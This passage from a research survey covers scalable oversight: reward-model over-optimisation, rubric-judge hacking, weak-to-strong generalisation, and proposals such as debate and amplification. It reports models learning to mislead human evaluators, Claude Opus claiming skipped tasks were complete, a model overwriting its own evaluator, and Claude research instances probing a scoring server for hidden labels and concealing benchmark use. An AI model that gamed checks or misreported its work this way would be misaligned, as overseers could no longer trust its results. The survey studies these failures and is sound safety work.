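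Some systematic errors also do limited harm, because the model can't exploit them for reward. When researchers replaced correct answers in the answer key with a model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. These errors follow a pattern, but it depends on the questions, which the model doesn't choose. The first premise of the general argument, that training reproduces the supervisor's mistakes, is therefore too broad. Training tends to average out random mistakes and reproduce systematic ones, and it can greatly multiply wrong approvals that the model can trigger.

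### Early evidence from reward models and human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to see what happens to true quality when a model trains against a reward model, but human labels were too expensive. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold score. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

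The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers call this *over-optimisation*. They found it both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the best. To measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* followed

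*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the score followed *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

Their analysis connects the fall to the kind of error in the proxy scores. If a proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would raise the gold score less than expected but never lower it. The gold score did fall, so the proxies must have had other errors. Those errors came from what the proxies failed to learn, not from careless labelling, because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. Larger proxies and more comparisons both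 helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues measured one model's agreement with another, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges. In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both tasks had known answers, which the evaluators didn't see.

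RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 9.4 points on the reading questions and 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became less accurate. On reading questions, when the reward model was trained for that task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the passage and to write programs that were harder to read.

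In the programming task, the researchers deliberately based the reward on weak tests. They had noticed that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that passed everything the evaluators tried. In this case the test suite and the human evaluators missed much the same errors, and training against the tests made the programs more convincing to people.

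These evaluators were weak judges even before the models had any RLHF, when they got more than 40% of two-way choices wrong. Three minutes is very little time for a passage that long, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters. The study shows that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead hurried people, but the size of the effect may differ for experts with enough time.

### Rubric judges in 2026

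Developers now often replace the human labeller with a language-model judge and a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each request. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. This lets developers use reinforcement learning on medical advice or scientific explanation, where no answer key exists.

Two studies from the data company Scale AI tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge for a long time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three frontier models from different companies all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge.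 Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

The weak judge tended to make the same few mistakes. For example, it marked a criterion as met when an answer covered only one of two required points or was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as often. This is what one would expect if training gradually finds whatever a judge is too generous about.

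In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

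Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. When the training judge made mistakes, it was almost always too lenient. It marked many criteria as met that the stronger judge rejected, but the reverse happened on at most 3.1% of criteria.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also a proxy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores without making the two curves diverge, but a bias that changes with the answers could cause divergence. The empty templates make a real loss of quality the more likely explanation. The Mahmoud study guards against one model's errors by requiring three models to reject a criterion, but this protection is weaker if the models' errors are correlated.

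In September, Scale Labs (2026) presented a remedy that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single shortcut always raises the score. The paper describes it as a one-line fix with almost no overhead. On science questions, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. It didn't raise the peak score much, and the score still fell 16.4 points after the peak.

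### Overselling in everyday use

Developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether the same thing happens in commercial models. Ryan Greenblatt gives a user's account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped parts of large tasks, typically the harder ones, and reported the tasks as complete. This happened mostly on work that a program can't easily check. When he asked whether the model had followed all of its instructions, it usually replied at once that it had not.

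He also had separate copies of the model review the work. Their reviews were reasonable in simple cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them, occasionally even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

Greenblatt suspects the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. His observations fit that explanation but can't establish it, because he had no comparison with models trained differently. He also says he uses AI in unusual ways, often leaving it to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of its ability. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where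 human experts often disagree about the result.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, takes a darker view in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. His host, Rob Wiblin, summarises him as saying that current training produces models that "want high scores", and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Researchers have seen something similar in small experiments, whether or not "want" is the right word. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite the program evaluating its code. Its first attempts to do this failed and became rarer, until it found a way that worked. In the end it cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

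### When a flawed judge remains useful

A flawed judge can still be useful. In the illustration, a developer who stops at round 3 has a model that is right 95.7% of the time, up from 30%. The real curves also begin with a genuine improvement. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model can safely move for a given amount of preference data, which earlier work had mostly left aside.

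It is hard to know when to stop training, because the judge's approval keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a better judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed as the model improved, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference panel's score peaked. The result is promising, but they needed the panel to find out that the signal worked, and nobody knows whether it would work on tasks where no panel is reliable.

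Some errors also never become a problem because the model doesn't find them or gains nothing from them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for planting known biases in a rubric judge. In one such experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. The survey also covers programming problems with tests that wrong programs could pass. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and wrong programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. This resembles the case in the illustration where the suite passes correct and test-fitting programs equally often, so training favours neither.

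Fresh labels can correct a judge after training has begun to exploit it. In the illustration, persuasive errors rise from 1% of answers at the start to 18% by round 20, so someone who checks 50 answers then should find about nine. If developers retrain the judge to accept only half of the persuasive errors, right answers recover to almost 99% within five rounds. But the checker must be able to recognise the errors. More labels from people who fall for the same errors would not correct the judge. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem in AI-written research, because training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

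Repairs have worked in several experiments where researchers knew what to look for. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, models had learned to win a judge's approval with empty or meaningless outputs. Retraining the judge on those outputs prevented all eight earlier collapses, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. Occasional use of an exact checker also helped. With a check every 10 steps, progress was delayed instead of levelling off. Preventing a collapse required a check every 2 steps, and even then the model kept producing the planted keyword.

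Repairing the judge's errors may help most among the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* argues that over-optimisation happens because a reward fails to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. It refines rubrics by comparing varied, high-quality answers, and reports that this substantially reduces over-optimisation. In the illustration, too, the judge's skill at rejecting plainly wrong answers stops helping after round 3, and only its ability to tell right answers from persuasive errors matters.

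A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. In the Mahmoud study, even after training with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models grading without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content.

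## Experiments on training strong models with weak labels

A large language model may know more about a task than the person who labels its training data. Training on that person's labels could bring out what the model knows, or it could teach the model to repeat the person's mistakes. Researchers can't yet test this with a model far more capable than people, so they train a large model on labels from a smaller one. The smaller model stands in for the person, and the larger one for the future system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced this design.

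### The design and its score

The experiment needs a task with known answers. The researchers split the training questions into two halves and proceed in three steps.

1. They train a small model, the *weak supervisor*, on the correct answers to the first half. It then answers the second half, and those answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
2. They train a large model, the *strong student*, on the weak labels. This training never uses the correct answers.
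3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model could do the task.

They then test all three models on new questions and compute the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. Even with a PGR of 1, this student would be wrong on 10% of questions. The PGR is also unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 86% and a ceiling of 90%, a one-point error in the student's measured score changes the PGR by 0.25.

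Burns and colleagues had reason to expect scores above 0, because a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to show the model which question to answer, without teaching it anything new.

### Results on language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The team used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The tasks were 22 yes-or-no language benchmarks, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and the comparisons of chatbot answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

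| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
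| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations: up by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

The *confidence loss* lets the student keep answers that differ from its supervisor's. Plain training pulls the student's answer towards the weak label, while the confidence loss pulls it towards a weighted average of the weak label and the student's current answer rounded to yes (1) or no (0). For the largest students, the weight on the student's own answer eventually reaches 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4, which rounds to 0. The target is then 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18, so training pushes the student further towards "no".

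The method works if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the weak labels, but would also strengthen the student's confident mistakes. It slightly reduced performance for smaller students. It also requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which was easy here because the researchers had balanced the benchmarks.

Students trained without it often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. The researchers could find that point only by checking against the correct answers, which they call cheating. In reward modelling, stopping early in this way, combined with the extra training on conversations, brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4.

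In his 2024 talk, Leike described the reward-modelling curves as "basically mostly flat", meaning that a much larger student did hardly any better with the same supervisor. He cared more about this result than about the language benchmarks. He took it as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because people become the weak supervisors once models surpass them, and training would then leave much of the models' ability unused. He warned that this was reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models.

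The three results don't follow the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Chess puzzles have a definite best move, yet the PGR was near 0 when the gap between supervisor and student was large. PGR was highest on the language benchmarks, which include moral judgements, social situations and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues hid the names of the individual benchmarks in their charts, so readers can't tell whether PGR was lower on the fuzzier ones.

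### When a student can outdo its labels

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must improve on its supervisor. In their setting, the models predict a number, such as a score, and the error is the average squared difference from the true number. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the *misfit*. Their main result is

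student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels. The proof treats each way of assigning scores as a point in space, and training takes the student to the point nearest to the supervisor among those it can reach. If the truth is also reachable, and the reachable points form a convex set (the line between any two of them stays inside), then the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at the student. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The set is convex, for example, when training changes only a model's final linear layer.

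In an invented example, a student model keeps the supervisor's errors that it can represent and loses the rest. The supervisor scores essays with two unrelated errors. It gives a bonus for length, which adds 0.09 to its squared error, and makes other mistakes that follow no pattern the student can represent, which add 0.16, for a total of 0.25. The student can represent both quality and length, so it learns the true quality plus the length bonus. Its error is 0.09, and the misfit, its squared difference from the supervisor, is 0.16. If the student could also represent the other mistakes, it would learn them too, so the misfit would be 0 and the student would be no better than its supervisor.

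Experiments by Burns and colleagues on science questions are consistent with this. They first built supervisors from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could copy their errors exactly. Students hardly improved on these supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels to match the supervisors' accuracy, and students did much better than these labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor that the student could copy, the student dropped the random errors but kept the supervisor's original ones, ending up roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors.

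Another experiment made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate by writing its answer into each question. Compared with the original language tasks, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theory from squared error to classification, deriving a similar inequality with the misfit measured as a KL divergence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor must be accurate on new cases and well calibrated (its confidence must match how often it is right), and the student must not train so long that it fits the supervisor's errors.

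The theorem doesn't let a developer measure improvement without an answer key. A student may also disagree with its supervisor because it is bad at the task. Charikar and colleagues allow for this with an extra error term that grows with the distance between the correct answers and the closest the student can come to them, but measuring that distance requires knowing the correct answers.

### Why reward modelling did worse

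Burns and colleagues left open why students did so much better on language benchmarks than on reward modelling. One possible cause is the quality of the preference labels. People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy preferences in datasets regardless of who or what labelled them. Models can't predict random variation in the labels, so noise limits how high any model can score.

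Uniform noise in the test labels wouldn't lower the PGR, though. If a share *e* of the labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy *a* scores *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a* on average. With 20% of labels flipped, the earlier accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% become 56%, 65% and 74%. The PGR is still 9/18 = 0.5, although the smaller gap makes it harder to measure precisely.

Noise in the labels used to train the ceiling model would tend to raise the PGR, because it lowers the ceiling. Sometimes the ceiling model scores below the student. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human labels with training it on labels from a 125-million-parameter model. The larger model scored 65.7 on average with the human labels and 66.7 with the small model's labels. It scored 70.0 when trained on only the 30% of labels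 about which the small model was most confident.

Reward models also tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score fell to 0.757 with half the labels randomised and to 0.532, close to chance, with all of them randomised.

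Shared habits among labellers are a more plausible cause of a low PGR. Labellers disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, but suppose they also share a subtle bias that a large model can learn from their labels and a small one can't. The ceiling model learns the bias and scores higher for it, because the test labels contain it too. A student that judges the answers better than the labellers did loses points. OpenAI's comparison data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much of the low PGR this explains.

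The language benchmarks may also have been unusually easy because the students had seen similar material in *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data included simple science questions like those in one of their benchmarks. On many of the language tasks they examined, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after training on correct answers, so their knowledge was easy to bring out.

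They tested this explanation on image recognition, using students that had learned from images without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42, so a student can outdo its supervisor without having seen labels for the task in pretraining. Object recognition is also a fuzzy task that people judge reliably, which suggests that a lack of written criteria doesn't by itself prevent the student from improving on weak labels.

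How well the student learns from weak labels seems to depend on whether it already represents the quality in question clearly. The extra training on ChatGPT conversations supports this for reward modelling. It used no information about which answers people preferred, yet it raised the PGR, even when the ceiling model received the same training. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, which may have given the student outside help.

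Prior knowledge doesn't guarantee success either, because weak labels can suppress an ability the model already has. The models' pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players, but some large students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse at the puzzles than models of the same size with no puzzle training.

Small models, rather than people, supervised all three kinds of task. The difference between their mistakes and people's therefore can't easily explain why one task did worse than another, but this difference may make all the results too optimistic. Larger students agreed less often with the small models' mistakes, even though training encouraged them to copy the labels. Models that learn from human writing should find human mistakes much easier to predict, and both the theory and the experiments with copyable errors suggest that this would reduce the gain. Burns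 and colleagues proposed checking the analogy by having third graders supervise strong models.

Gains on familiar data may not carry over to a new setting. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's learning when the data change, and proposes using a model's internal activations to decide which weak labels to trust. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines the same risk in reward models that learn preferences in one domain and are then applied to another where preferences differ.

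### Nine Claude instances on the same problem

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a student model on weak labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a kind of task on which plain training had done badly in 2023.

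Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude instances reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computation and model use. Each instance had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the instances shared findings through a forum. When the researchers gave no starting directions, the instances soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost triple the human score.

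Several of the methods, like the confidence loss, used the student's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the training examples whose labels best matched patterns in the student's internal representations. Another reached 0.78 by estimating how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example and combining each weak label with the student's initial prediction. A third reached 0.93, partly by rewarding the student for giving answer A the same probability of being better than answer B regardless of the order in which the two appear.

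Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They adjusted the settings for the new data but did not change the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

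A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, produced no clear gain. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the most effective method, but according to the full report, it used the method that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore remain untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain to the base model's initial preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked it only for a one-word choice between A and B, without any reasoning. If so, this is another case where the result depends on how accessible the student's knowledge is.

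The Claude instances also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. On code, instances ran the programs against tests to find out which worked. Some instances trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

The instances also extracted correct labels from the scoring server. Each question had only two possible labels, so an instance could find the correct one by changing its prediction for that question, resubmitting and checking whether the PGR rose. Instances did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacks. The researchers reserved the mathematics and code tasks for testing transfer, partly because those tasks were so easy to exploit.

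The instances could submit as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Choosing the best of many scored attempts favours lucky ones, so the method would probably score below 0.97 on new preference data. The result of 0.94 on mathematics makes it unlikely that luck explains most of the gain. But the researchers also found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and code data kept working on the harder test problems, so an ordinary test on unfamiliar data can miss this kind of shortcut.

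### Hard fuzzy tasks

Preference prediction is fuzzy, but it comes with human labels, and people can usually tell whether a present-day chatbot answer is good. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused for a good part of 2025 on tasks that are both fuzzy and hard, without making much progress. He didn't know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning can't help.

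This guess can't account for the poor reward-modelling results of 2023, because those students scored each answer without writing out any reasoning, much as the students on the language benchmarks did. The guess could still explain why methods that help a judge reason, such as pointing out flaws, fail on quick judgements like which of two replies sounds friendlier. Labels are easiest to collect for quick judgements, so the fuzzy tasks that would benefit most from reasoning may be the ones without trustworthy labels. One could test the guess by checking whether the strongest model becomes more accurate on each labelled task when it has time to reason.

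Later results haven't settled the matter. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Anthropic's follow-up on ten measurable alignment failures, again gave the AI researchers a score to improve. Anthropic (2026) monitored 1,601 runs and found cheating in 2.4% of them, including resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score and hiding the use of benchmark data from an automated reviewer.

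### The answer key behind the score

Calculating a PGR requires correct answers both to train the ceiling model and to mark the tests. Burns and colleagues checked their students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. In the Anthropic study, the Claude instances couldn't see the correct labels directly, but the server used those labels to calculate every score. The developers therefore used an oracle to choose how to train the student, although the training itself didn't use one.

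That is reasonable if a method chosen on labelled tasks also works on unlabelled ones. Anthropic hopes to find methods general enough to train AI researchers that can evaluate fuzzier work. The same method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and nobody would have known about this difference without answer keys.

Disagreement between models is easier to measure because it doesn't require an answer key, but it can't replace one. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus misfit (its disagreement with the strong model) is smallest. The misfit can be calculated from predictions alone, but calculating the supervisor's error requires the correct answers. Using several supervisors doesn't solve this problem because, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) points out, predictions without labels can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share.

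## How AI systems can be used to evaluate AI systems

A reader who can't find the mistake in a long proof can often confirm it once someone points it out. Several proposals for scalable oversight use AI systems to point out mistakes, so that people only have to make judgements they can make well. All of them assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

### Is evaluating easier than producing?

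Leike defends this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Formal problems are his strongest example. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but can't quickly find one. Software bugs are often similar. Finding one may take days, but once a reviewer supplies an input that crashes the program, anyone can confirm the bug by running the program on that input.

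Leike also uses consumer products as an example. Buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either, but they need a laboratory to tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims, and poor supplements often flood the market.

Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5%, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Committees can also agree because they make the same mistakes. He limits his claim to judging whether a paper gets into NeurIPS, which may differ from judging whether it advances science.

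Some tasks are harder to evaluate than to do. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone has forged it. Leike also warns that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw deliberately hidden in it.

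The assumption is also doubtful for research directions, because a direction may take years to fail and an experienced researcher may distrust it without being able to say why. Omissions are also hard to check. To confirm that a report leaves out nothing important, a reader has to think of everything it could have included, whereas one page is enough to confirm an error. An AI system can help by naming something missing, although the reader must still decide whether it matters.

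### Three ways to review a long report

Suppose an AI system has studied the experiments on a newly trained model and written a 400-page report, in 20 chapters of 20 pages, which concludes that the model is safe. A supervisor has to decide whether to reward it. She can judge a single page well but has no time to read all 400.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, which starts with single pages and works up to the whole report. A model first learns to imitate the supervisor's answers to questions about single pages. To answer a question about a whole chapter, she asks the model about each of its 20 pages and combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate these combined answers, so it can answer questions about a chapter by itself. In the next round, she asks it about all 20 chapters to reach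 a verdict on the report, and one more round would cover 8,000 pages.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model *M*. Each round trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), without an external reward function. The process starts from what *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls a "baseline human judgement". Here that is the supervisor's unaided answer about one page and her way of splitting questions and combining answers, and the model learns both.

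If each of 400 answers, one per page, has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^400, or about 1.8%. This does little harm if the report's conclusion would hold despite a few wrong answers, but it is serious if the conclusion depends on every answer being right.

*Recursive reward modelling* instead splits up the work of judging the report. It extends the reward modelling that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each trained agent then helps people give feedback to the next.

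One agent writes the report and a second names its greatest weakness, for instance that chapter 12 tests the model only in English. The supervisor decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then scores the report. The second agent needs feedback too, so people also have to judge its objections, perhaps with help from a third agent that criticises them. The method relies on objections being easier to judge than reports.

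Leike describes the simplest case as a game with a yes-or-no verdict. Let φ(*x*, *y*) be true if plan *x* stands despite objection *y*. The agent that proposes the plan is trying to achieve

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*),

which means that there is a plan *x* such that for every objection *y* the plan stands. In the example, *x* is the report. The base judgement is φ, the supervisor's verdict on the report in light of one objection. She never considers every objection, because the second agent is supposed to find the strongest one. A bad report will therefore pass if that agent misses the fatal objection or keeps it to itself.

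*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes *debate*, in which two agents compete to convince a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

Suppose Alice says the report supports its conclusion and Bob says it doesn't, because chapter 12 compares two versions of the model that had received different instructions. Alice replies that page 231 lists the same instructions for both. Bob answers that the table on page 236 shows a difference, and the judge checks the table.

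The base judgement is the verdict on this last point. It is also evidence about the whole report, because Bob could have attacked any chapter. If he is a strong debater and his best attack fails, his other attacks would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur can't evaluate professional moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player. The comparison works only if debaters commit to their best arguments, so a debater who switches to a new argument loses.

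It is unclear how much the judge of a debate has to understand. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman hopes that people will end up fully understanding why an answer is correct. Irving and colleagues also consider judges who understand only the logic of the argument. Suppose the debaters agree that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that the forgetful functor is unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still tell that she is wrong.

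Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and say only experiments can show whether people judge such debates well enough. They also worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to win whatever he argues.

### Debate and the class PSPACE

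To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Such a judge can answer questions in the class P without help. If a model supplies a solution *x* for it to check, the judge can answer questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with *y*, the judge can answer questions of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), as in Leike's game.

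Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can answer every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^40 (about a trillion). She must also say how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge does some addition and tests that one number for primality, instead of testing a trillion.

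The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also treats as true whatever the judge's algorithm accepts. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that the models' abilities, not human supervision, will set the limit. The approach depends on their claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

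### Human judgement as an oracle

Real debaters have limited computing power, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper models human judgement as a black-box oracle *O*, in the complexity theorists' sense, because nobody can write that judgement down as an algorithm.

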